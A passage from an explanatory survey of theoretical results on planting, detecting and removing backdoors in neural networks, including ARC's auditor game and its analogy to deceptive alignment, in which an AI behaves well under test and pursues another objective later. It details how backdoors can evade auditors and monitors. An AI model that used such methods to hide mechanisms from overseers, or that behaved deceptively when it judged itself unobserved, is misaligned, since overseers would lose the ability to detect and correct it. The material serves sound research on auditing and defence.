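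Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof, which assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. The evidence is weaker than for the cosine network because no reduction from worst-case problems supports that assumption.

The sketch also covers cases where detection is easy. For example, its conditions allow a network with a million inputs and a million hidden units, and a secret direction spread evenly over 100 inputs, along which the variance is 2 instead of 1. The weights attached to each of those 100 inputs then have a variance of 1.01. When a variance of 1 is estimated from a million units, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Each affected input therefore stands out by about seven standard deviations, while the largest chance deviation among a million inputs is about five, so diagonal thresholding would easily find the direction. By the thresholds for sparse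 PCA, the extra variance would have to be below roughly 0.1 to make detection hard in this example. Adding hidden units would lower that limit, because each unit provides another sample.

The secret gives an attacker little advantage here as well. For Gaussian weights, the average output of the ReLUs is proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can push it over the threshold by making the input longer. If the variance along the secret direction is at most 2, an attacker who knows that direction can raise the average by a factor of at most √2 over an ordinary input of the same length.

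Both networks have a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results a proof of concept because people usually train the random weights further. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by AISI, lists as an open problem whether there is a more general method that does not depend on special structure such as cosines.

### Tampering that unlimited computing cannot reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks and prove that the backdoor's secret gives its owner an advantage. Their theorem covers networks that meet three constraints.

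The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix A that compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs, and training must leave it unchanged. Engineers use such compressions because they approximately preserve distances between inputs. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

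The secret is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes every entry by one unit but barely affects the first layer's outputs, and so barely affects the network's final output. The cosine secret has the opposite effect, making the network respond differently to similar inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that pairs of different inputs with almost the same output could cause false matches or missed ones in sensitive systems.

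Clean networks contain lists like this by chance, and the malicious trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing one of them. Suppose that n = 10,000 and m = 100, so n/m = 100. For a typical list of signs, each of the 100 first-layer outputs is about 100 in size. The chance that a given output is below 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ in size is only about 10⁻³⁰, and all 100 must be that small. But there are 2^10,000 lists, so about 2 × 10²⁰ of them are expected to qualify.

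Planting a list changes the distribution of A slightly. Bogdanov and colleagues show that it changes each matrix's probability in proportion to the number of qualifying lists the matrix contains, so a matrix with 10 per cent more than average becomes 10 per cent more likely to appear. This number varies little between random matrices, so the clean and altered distributions are close. Their total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. In the example, this bound is 0.1.

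A simple test gets close to this limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, a clean matrix has a million weights and the sum is about 1,000,000. In an altered matrix, each of the 100 rows has almost no component along z, which lowers the sum by about 100. The standard deviation of the sum is about 1,400, so an auditor who guesses from the sum is right 51.4 per cent of the time if half the matrices are altered. The theorem implies that no other test, even with unlimited computing time, can do much better, because the weights, like the tosses of the biased coin, contain too little information.

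The guarantee holds even against auditors with unlimited time, but it allows them a small advantage of order √(m/n), which is more than the cryptographic definition permits. An auditor who can examine many networks from the same trainer could exploit this advantage. If the trainer alters all of them independently, adding up the sums for 800 networks would reduce the error rate to about one in six, and using 3,200 networks would reduce it to about one in forty.

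### The size of the secret's advantage

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by how much closer the secret lets someone bring the outputs of two different inputs. An outsider can change one input by one unit, which moves each first-layer output by about 1. Finding a change with a much smaller effect appears infeasible without the secret. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time method can reliably keep the changes in all the outputs below 1/m^ε for any fixed ε > 0. In the example, the secret reduces these changes to about 10⁻²⁸.

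The theorem guarantees a strength of about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion of the later layers. The figures below are for m = 100 and ignore constants, smaller factors and distortion.

| Inputs (n) | n/m | How often the sum-of-squares test is right | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 54.5% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.4% | 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50.4% | 10²⁹⁷ |

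More compression makes the tampering harder to detect and the secret more powerful at the same time.

The later layers weaken the guarantee. The theorem allows leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small slope, often 0.01. Each layer with that slope can distort distances by a factor of up to 100. In the example with n/m = 100, ten such layers would lower the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to 10⁷, and fourteen would eliminate the guarantee. The actual strength may be higher, since the bound assumes the worst case at every layer. Numbers as small as 10⁻²⁸ also require far more precision than the common 32-bit format provides. Rounding the altered weights to that format would shift the first-layer outputs by about a millionth.

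Bogdanov and colleagues tried four general-purpose search methods on small single-layer networks. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted list gave a result of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best alternatives found by three of the methods gave results between 0.03 and 0.13. The fourth method, LLL, can find a planted list if it is extreme enough, but failed on milder ones in tests with up to 50 inputs. An auditor with unlimited time could still recognise the altered matrices, because no list in a clean matrix of this size gives a result close to 10⁻¹⁰ by chance. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can recognise them, but have not proved it.

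They also trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier applied to its output was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The constraints therefore still allow useful learning, at least on an easy task. But √(m/n) is 0.57 here, so the theorem gives little information about whether an auditor could detect the tampering. They leave calculating the exact distance for such cases to future work.

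### Finding the secret without proving that anyone planted it

Clean networks have the same weakness as backdoored ones, although perhaps no one knows how to exploit it. An audit that looked only for signs of tampering would miss this weakness in a clean network. In the example, an exhaustive search of either kind of network would find about 10²⁰ qualifying lists, and an auditor could not tell from them whether a trainer had planted one.

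If somebody produces one of the lists using ordinary computers, then under the lattice assumption they must have planted it or obtained it from the person who did, because nobody could have found it from the finished weights in a reasonable time. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using this as a proof of ownership. A trainer can show that a model is theirs by revealing the list, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs. A leaked secret would incriminate a malicious trainer in the same way.

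### Networks that contain obfuscated programs

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, take an approach that does not need a random first layer. They assume that an honest firm trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. A firm might obfuscate the network to protect its trade secrets or to prevent others from extracting training data from the weights.

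It has been proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a malicious firm can release a backdoored network that no polynomial-time auditor can distinguish from an honestly obfuscated one, even with all the weights. The firm converts the network into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The backdoor can also be non-replicable, meaning that examples of its use do not help anyone produce new ones. The cosine backdoor lacks this property. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to an auditor who has the weights.

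The theorem depends heavily on what counts as an honest model. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the clean networks must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than networks with a random first layer. An obfuscated network would also look different from an ordinary trained one, so an auditor who can insist on a network straight from training could refuse it, and the theorem would no longer apply. But auditors would lose this option if obfuscation became practical and firms used it routinely.

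Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether practical obfuscation methods could achieve something similar. They extend the result to language models by also assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, because a language model's inputs are words and cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

### Who controls the random numbers

The cosine, ReLU and compression backdoors all rely on the trainer's control of the first layer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not exclude the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the randomness. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. Either approach works when the customer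 knows which algorithm to run and only needs someone else's computers. Both are much harder to apply when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise and cannot specify the algorithm in advance.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data can do less. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Each label records whether a secret rule counts that example as a trigger. If training on these examples makes the model follow the rule, then training is a method for learning the rule from examples. An auditor with equally many labelled examples from the same source could repeat the training to approximate the rule. It also follows that if no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training cannot install it.

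Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the backdoor and the auditor's reconstruction became accurate together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a problem related to LWE. Because of the theorem, the cosine backdoor has to use another channel, such as the initial random numbers.

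However, the theorem does not make poisoned models easy to audit. Kaneko assumes that the auditor already has a representative set of triggers and non-triggers, which is often the hardest thing to obtain. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who choose training inputs to match a secret key.

### What carries over to language models

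Large language models do not meet the conditions of the random-layer theorems. The compression theorem needs a first layer that stays frozen, but training adjusts a language model's first layer with all the others. The bi-Lipschitz constraint also rules out compression in any later layer. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore had to use a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture, since a classifier with ten outputs would break the constraint. They also cite papers from 2026 that claim extensions to pre-trained image classifiers, though the guarantees are computational or based on experiments.

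If a malicious trainer altered a language model's initial weights in one of these ways and then trained the whole model normally, the alteration would stay as hard to detect as it was at the start. The same argument as before applies, because the training procedure is the same whether or not the initial weights were altered. But none of these results shows that the trainer could still use the planted secret after training had changed the first layer.

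The backdoors also differ from the hidden misbehaviour that worries people who audit language models. The secret's owner can flip a classification or make two inputs look alike to the network, but only by altering the input in particular ways, and the network has no objective of its own. A concealed objective would have to influence what a model does across many situations. The obfuscation theorem comes closest to covering this, since an obfuscated network could contain almost any program, but it applies only to deliberately obfuscated networks.

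All of these constructions also need someone who knows a secret and arranges the weights around it. Nobody does this when a developer trains its own model with honestly generated random numbers. Training might still produce an objective that is hard to find, but no theorem here shows that it would, or that finding the objective would be as hard as solving a lattice problem.

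## A game between a backdoor planter and an auditor

An auditor who cannot tell from a model's weights whether it contains a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when the model receives it as input. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility as a game.

The models in the game output 0 or 1 for every input, and they all belong to a class that both players know, such as all networks of a certain design. The game has five steps.

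1. The attacker, who knows the auditor's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives the original model with a fresh random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger.
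5. The auditor accepts or rejects the input.

The auditor sees all the weights, knows ε and can run the model on as many random inputs as time allows, but never sees the other model. An auditor who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

### Why the trigger is random

The attacker has to plant a backdoor that works on an input someone else picked, like a dishonest firm that must get a particular loan application approved and cannot change its contents. Without this rule, the original and backdoored models would be interchangeable, because an attacker could take any two models that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either one the original.

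The order of the moves also matters. Consider models that answer 1 on a single 64-bit string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original, it could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored model that answers 1 on some other random string. Whichever model the auditor received, the string on which it answers 1 would be random and unrelated to the input supplied with it. The model would almost certainly answer 0 on that input, so the auditor could only guess which model it had.

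Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to an original model first, and the original's special string will almost never be the trigger. The backdoored model must output 1 on the trigger, so the trigger becomes its special string. The auditor looks up the model's special string, sees that it matches the input it has just received, and rejects.

### How this differs from checking the weights

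Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in California. In a companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, they call the task in the game "dynamic detection" and call inspecting a model without any particular input "static detection".

An auditor can sometimes catch a backdoor by checking inputs as the model runs (dynamic detection) even when inspecting the weights beforehand (static detection) would fail. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for some networks, even unlimited computing barely helps an auditor decide whether someone tampered with the weights. In the game, unlimited computing is enough whenever the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The auditor also doesn't have to search for a secret string, because the attacker must submit it to use the backdoor.

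The drawback is that the auditor has to check every input for as long as the model is in use, and false alarms add up. A method that wrongly rejects one ordinary input in a thousand would block a million requests a day on a service that handles a billion. The check must also run before anyone acts on the model's answer, since a later warning may be too late.

### VC dimension

How small ε must be depends on how flexible the class of models is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers (2^d patterns for d inputs).

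Rules that answer 1 to every number above some cut-off and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 1. A single number can get either answer, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, because a line can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen patterns.

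Christiano and colleagues prove that an auditor with unlimited computing power can win with probability tending to 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If either formula gives less than one half, that bound is one half instead.

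### How the attacker and the auditor play

The upper limit comes from an attacker who picks d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original model has a random pattern of answers on the d − 1 rare inputs. If the trigger is one of these, the attacker switches to the model with that one answer flipped. A random pattern with one answer flipped is still random, so the auditor learns nothing from it and has to guess whenever a rare input arrives, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε.

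To predict the original model's output on the input being checked, the auditor runs the suspect model on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains a replica on the results, and runs the replica on that input. If the suspect model is backdoored, the chance that the random sample contains any input on which it disagrees with the original is at most one in five. If the sample contains none, the replica has been trained only on outputs that match the original's. Because the trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose the original, it is a typical input for that replica, and the replica's output on it will probably match the original's.

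One replica may still have learned from a bad example, so the auditor trains many on separate samples and rejects the input if most of their outputs differ from the suspect model's. Christiano and colleagues adapted this voting method from earlier work on poisoned training data. Their learning method for the replicas has the best possible error rate, up to a constant factor, but takes exponential time.

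### A network with 100 billion parameters

ARC treats the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters, so d would be about 10¹¹ for a network with 100 billion parameters. The true value can be higher for deep networks, but if each parameter takes up 16 bits, d is at most 1.6 × 10¹², because producing 2^d patterns takes at least 2^d different networks. With d = 10¹¹, the theorem gives the following figures.

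| Share of inputs the backdoor may change (ε) | Probability of winning that the auditor can guarantee | Upper limit on any guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 50% | 95% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.85% | 99.995% |

A random query has about a 5 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of matching a secret 64-bit string, so finding the string this way is practically impossible. An auditor who instead waited for it to arrive would make a mistake in fewer than one in ten million rounds of the game.

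These figures assume unlimited computing power. For ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the method in the proof trains each replica on 2 × 10¹⁴ examples and needs about 1,400 replicas to bring the risk that bad examples sway the vote below one in a thousand. Ordinary training might need far fewer examples than the worst-case theory requires, but ARC points out that this would help the auditor too.

ARC also argues that a backdoor that arises in training would probably be rare enough. If ε were much larger than 1/d, and the training set had about as many examples as the network has parameters, the set would contain many inputs on which the good and bad models disagree. Training on these inputs would tend to correct the bad behaviour. With 10¹¹ examples and ε = 10⁻⁹, there would be about a hundred such inputs.

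Christiano and colleagues describe another method, which does not train replicas from scratch. The auditor draws one model at random from the class, strongly favouring those that agree with the suspect model on most inputs, and checks whether it gives the same answer as the suspect model. A backdoor that changes the answers on only a share ε of inputs has little effect on which models mostly agree with the suspect model. With the settings in their proof, it changes the probability of drawing any particular model by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The guarantee is weaker than the one for voting by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think this method is more promising in practice, because an auditor could approximate it by making random changes to the weights.

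### When the auditor has limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the auditor can win with any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided ε is below some fixed inverse power of the input length and of 1/δ. The condition on ε is necessary because when ε is too large, even an auditor with unlimited computing power fails.

A class is efficiently learnable in the standard sense, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, if a polynomial-time algorithm can reconstruct any of its members from random examples. For every distribution of inputs, the reconstruction must, with high probability, match the original on all but a small share of inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the auditor can use the learning algorithm to train the replicas.

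Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are networks of logical gates whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time auditor wins noticeably more than half the time against some attackers, even if the backdoor changes the answer to just one input.

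The original model in the proof is an obfuscated program whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored model gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The proof compares both with an intermediate program, which contains an altered key and a stored answer for the trigger. The altered key gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the answer on the trigger. If the stored answer is right, the program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Storing the wrong answer instead turns the program into the backdoored model. An auditor who could detect that change could predict the right answer on the trigger, which looks random to anyone who has only the altered key.

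The game therefore has a statistical-computational gap like that of planted clique. Suppose the inputs have 128 bits and each circuit can be described in a million bits. The VC dimension is then at most a million, and a backdoor on one input has ε of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An auditor with unlimited time would lose less than once in 10³¹ games, whereas a polynomial-time auditor can do little better than guess as the inputs get longer. The evidence for this gap is a proof from cryptographic assumptions, while the evidence for the gap in planted clique is the failure of known methods.

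Every circuit has an equivalent neural network, so no fast method can protect every network if the assumptions hold. However, someone has to build the hard cases deliberately.

### What the auditor computes for a decision tree

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no replicas, provided that the number of leaves is polynomial in the input length and all inputs are equally likely.

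Suppose each input has 20 bits. The original tree first tests bit 1. If bit 1 is 0, the tree tests bit 2 and outputs that bit's value. If bit 1 is 1, the tree tests bit 3 and outputs the opposite of that bit's value. The tree has four leaves, and every input reaches one of them after two tests.

Suppose the trigger is a 20-bit string that begins 01, so the original tree outputs 1. To output 0 on this string alone, the backdoored tree continues after bit 2 and compares each of the other 18 bits with the trigger. At the first mismatch, it outputs 1, as the original does. If all 18 match, it outputs 0. This tree has 22 leaves, and the trigger reaches its leaf only after 20 checks.

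The auditor runs the tree on the input and counts the different bits the tree reads. If the count is k, a random input would reach the same leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The auditor rejects the input when this probability is at most δ/s, where s is the largest number of leaves allowed. With s = 22 and δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 1/220, so the auditor rejects any input for which the tree reads eight or more bits. It accepts an input to the original tree, which reads two bits, and rejects the trigger, which requires 20.

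The attacker could choose an original tree that already has long paths, but this would cause few false alarms. A tree has at most s leaves, so if each suspicious leaf has probability at most δ/s, together they have probability at most δ, or 10 per cent here.

The attacker cannot use a short path for the trigger either. Any input that matches the trigger on the bits that either tree reads follows the trigger's path through each tree, so the trees disagree on that input too. If the original tree reads two bits and the backdoored tree reads k, such inputs make up at least 2^(−k−2) of the total. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², about 0.00002 in this example, so k must be at least 14, well above the cut-off of eight.

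The auditor runs the tree only once, on the input in question. Training a replica would require many runs, so the defence is faster than any method based on learning. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the model arrived at its answer instead of predicting what the answer should have been. But the calculation depends on the bits being independent and evenly distributed, which is rarely true of real data.

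### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system works out which behaviour is rewarded in training and behaves well while it seems to be in training or under test, so that it can pursue a different objective later. In the analogy, the original model is reliably cooperative and the backdoored model is deceptive. The distribution of inputs is the training distribution, and the trigger is an input that leads the model to infer that it is no longer being tested.

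Dynamic detection suits this problem because a developer can monitor a model in use and intervene when it receives a suspicious input. The similarity is weaker in other respects. The deceptive model comes from ordinary training, in which nobody chooses a function or holds a secret. Its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation rather than on a random draw.

The proof that unlimited computing is enough depends heavily on the trigger being random. A replica helps the auditor only if it does not learn to misbehave on the trigger. But if training produced deception in the suspect model, the same kind of training may produce it in the replicas, which could then respond to the same signs that the test is over. They would give the same answer as the suspect model, and the vote would approve it. ARC concludes that this defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy between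 a planted backdoor and deception that arises in training. It has a similar worry about other methods that replace a strange model with a more typical one, because training may favour deceptive strategies.

The circuit theorem raises the question of whether gradient descent, the standard training procedure, could hide a mechanism as thoroughly as deliberate obfuscation does. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training data, and it is not designed to hide anything. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, and ARC notes that people still understand little about how most of these networks work.

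That is a reason for concern, but people's failure to understand a network is much weaker evidence than a proof that no fast test exists. Researchers have studied the inner workings of large networks for far less time than they have studied planted cliques, and a test could recognise suspicious inputs without explaining the whole network.

Kaneko proves that poisoned labels cannot install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn, which limits what training can hide. Kaneko notes that the obstacle in the circuit theorem arises because the attacker chooses the function directly. Kaneko's theorem leaves open the case of deceptive alignment, where no one labels examples as triggers and the training data may contain none.

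A developer who trains its own model also has information that the auditor in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, anyone with the secret key could use it to calculate the right answer and recognise the trigger immediately. The record of a training run might be similarly useful. ARC now hopes to monitor training and detect structure as it enters the model.

ARC proposes several changes that would bring the game closer to the real problem. The original model could be learned from a dataset. The attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the attacker's computation could be limited. The auditor could receive a record of the attacker's computation, which would represent watching the training process.

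### Can an auditor defend a class that nobody can learn?

A defence that does not depend on learning would be more valuable if retraining may reproduce the problem. The decision-tree method is one example, but it does not show that defence is possible where learning is not. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether polynomial-size decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples when all inputs are equally likely. Such trees can be learned efficiently if the learner can choose the inputs, and an auditor who has the tree can do that.

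Christiano and colleagues give an artificial class that is defendable but not learnable. Each of its models answers every input at random, independently of the others. No fast algorithm can learn such a model from examples. But any two of the models disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal backdoored model, and the auditor can safely accept everything. If each model may also have one exception to its random answers, the attacker can choose a legal backdoored model, but the auditor only needs to check whether the input is that exception. The models in this class rely on an enormous shared table of random answers, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace it.

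A natural candidate is the class of polynomial-size Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using "and", "or" and "not". These are equivalent to circuits whose number of layers grows like log n for n input bits. They are not efficiently learnable if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, but nobody knows whether they are defendable.

The obvious adaptation of the decision-tree method fails for formulas. An auditor might look for a gate, meaning a single "and" or "or", that receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four bits has the original formula

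x₃ and x₄

and the backdoored formula

((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The backdoored formula simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)", in which the first bracket is true for only one input in eight. With 31 bits, the corresponding bracket would be true for about one input in a billion, and the auditor would notice it. But in the longer form, every gate receives each combination of values with probability at least 1/8, however many bits there are, so nothing looks unusual. An auditor would have to rewrite the formula first, which Christiano and colleagues suggest as a possible defence.

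Researchers have tried a less formal version of the idea on language models, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none did so across all the models and tasks they tried. They think such methods may already be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

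The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists problems that the UK's AI Security Institute wants researchers to work on. One that it describes as a central theoretical challenge is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a class, and the question about Boolean formulas also appears open.

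## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detecting backdoors would matter less if an auditor could make any suspect model safe, whether or not it contained a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks, even when the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. The auditor has only black-box access to the model and does not try to detect tampering.

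### Asking about random inputs instead

Suppose that each input x is a string of n bits, and that the correct answer f(x) is the parity of some fixed but unknown subset of those bits. If two strings are added bit by bit modulo 2, their answers add in the same way. For any string r, therefore,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r) (mod 2).

To evaluate f(x), the auditor picks r at random, submits x + r and r to the suspect model, and adds the two answers. The auditor never submits x, so a trigger at x has no effect.

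For example, let the inputs have four bits and let f be the parity of the first, third and fourth. The correct answer for 1011 is 1, but a backdoored model answers 0 on that string. If r is 0110, the auditor submits 1101 and 0110. The model correctly answers 0 and 1, which add up to 1.

The string r is equally likely to be any string, and so is x + r. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, its answers on r and x + r are each wrong with probability 1 per cent, whatever x is and whichever inputs the attacker corrupted, so their sum is wrong with probability at most 2 per cent. The auditor can reduce this error by repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote.

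| Repetitions | Queries | Probability of a wrong answer (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 11 | 22 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 21 | 42 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Voting helps as long as the model is wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs, because each sum is then right more than half the time. The method also defeats the signature backdoor, since a random string almost never contains a valid signature.

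The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random u and use the program to add x + u and y − u. This would not stop an attacker who corrupted every sum involving x, which is a tiny share of all sums. Randomised smoothing, an established defence that takes a vote over inputs close to x, has a similar weakness, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the parity example the attacker cannot do this, because each query on its own is completely random.

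### When removal is cheaper than retraining

An auditor who knows that the answers are parities could discard the suspect model and learn the subset from labelled examples. But with 10,000 bits and 1 per cent of the labels wrong, elimination is infeasible, as it was for the noisy parity equations. The suspect model is useful, even though it is untrusted, because the auditor can choose its inputs. Evaluating f on each of the 10,000 strings that contain a single 1 takes 420,000 queries and reveals the whole subset.

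The same approach works for some functions that are not parities. If bits are written as +1 and −1, parities become products, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If a suspect model disagrees with this function on 1 per cent of inputs, each weight in the model's sum differs from the true one by at most 0.02. An attacker therefore can't hide any of the four products or make a fifth look important. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, finds all the products with large weights by querying the model. The auditor then ignores the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples.

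The cleaned model depends on the suspect model only through the list of products, which the attacker could not influence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues base their definition of security on this kind of independence. Here, it means the cleaned model must have almost the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier provides.

Their theorem covers functions in which every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. These include decision trees with a depth of up to log₂ n, which is about 10 for 1,000 input bits. The standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes on the order of n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits, whereas a model can be cleaned with a number of queries polynomial in n. However, τ is only 2/n for these trees, and the theorem requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², which for 1,000 bits is one error in 36 million inputs.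 This limit is probably stricter than necessary. An error rate of ε shifts each weight by at most 2ε, which suggests that one error in several thousand would be tolerable.

### Predicting quantities

Many models predict a number instead of choosing between two answers. Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n real numbers and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. The method for bits fails here because x − r may lie outside the region, where the model's accuracy is unknown. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The auditor extends a straight line through the model's answers at these points to find the value at x, then takes the median over many repetitions. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the function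 from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

However, this magnifies small errors. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.07 per cent of the radius. If x is at the centre, the two points are typically about a thousandth of the radius apart, so extending the line to the centre magnifies errors roughly a thousandfold. The theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the true value only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs.

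An attacker can exploit this magnification by slightly slanting ordinary answers, which can move the answer at x anywhere within the permitted error. A second method uses clean examples to measure the slant and subtract it. The answers are then right on average, and errors grow by a factor of about n^(9/10) instead of n. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. This method assumes that any noise in the clean labels is random, not malicious.

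For polynomials of degree d in n input variables, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, and some growth of this kind is unavoidable. An example is the function (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. It equals 1 at the centre, but with 10,000 input variables it is below 1/10,000 in all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of the ball's volume. A model that always answers 0 is therefore extremely accurate on typical inputs, whether the true function is this one or zero. An auditor who can only query that model cannot tell whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

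### What the auditor must know about the task

In these theorems, the attacker can choose the trigger but has no control over the distribution of inputs or the true answers, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger.

The auditor can check the suspect model's error rate with on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples, where ε is the largest rate the theorem allows. Checking that the true function is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a sum of a few heavy products is usually harder. The theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. Some assumption about the task is necessary, because if the correct answers are like a random table, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in that case removing a backdoor takes about as much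 data as training a new model.

As far as is known, nobody has shown that language tasks have a suitable structure. To imitate the method for bits, an auditor would have to replace a prompt with several others. Each would have to look like a random ordinary prompt, and together their correct answers would have to determine the correct answer to the original. Paraphrases stay close to the original, so they may preserve the trigger. Random strings of tokens would avoid it, but a model's accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence about its answers to nonsense. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions that are common in real data would work, and whether access to the weights would help.

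### Correcting an answer or flagging an input

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether it is ever possible to correct a model's answers to malicious inputs without being able to detect those inputs. They assume an honest trainer and an attacker who only supplies inputs, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so their results do not directly cover planted backdoors.

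The trainer publishes a model, and the attacker studies it and sends back an input. In defence by detection, the auditor must flag the input if the model answers it wrongly. In defence by mitigation, the auditor may give a correct answer instead of flagging the input. In both cases, the auditor may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

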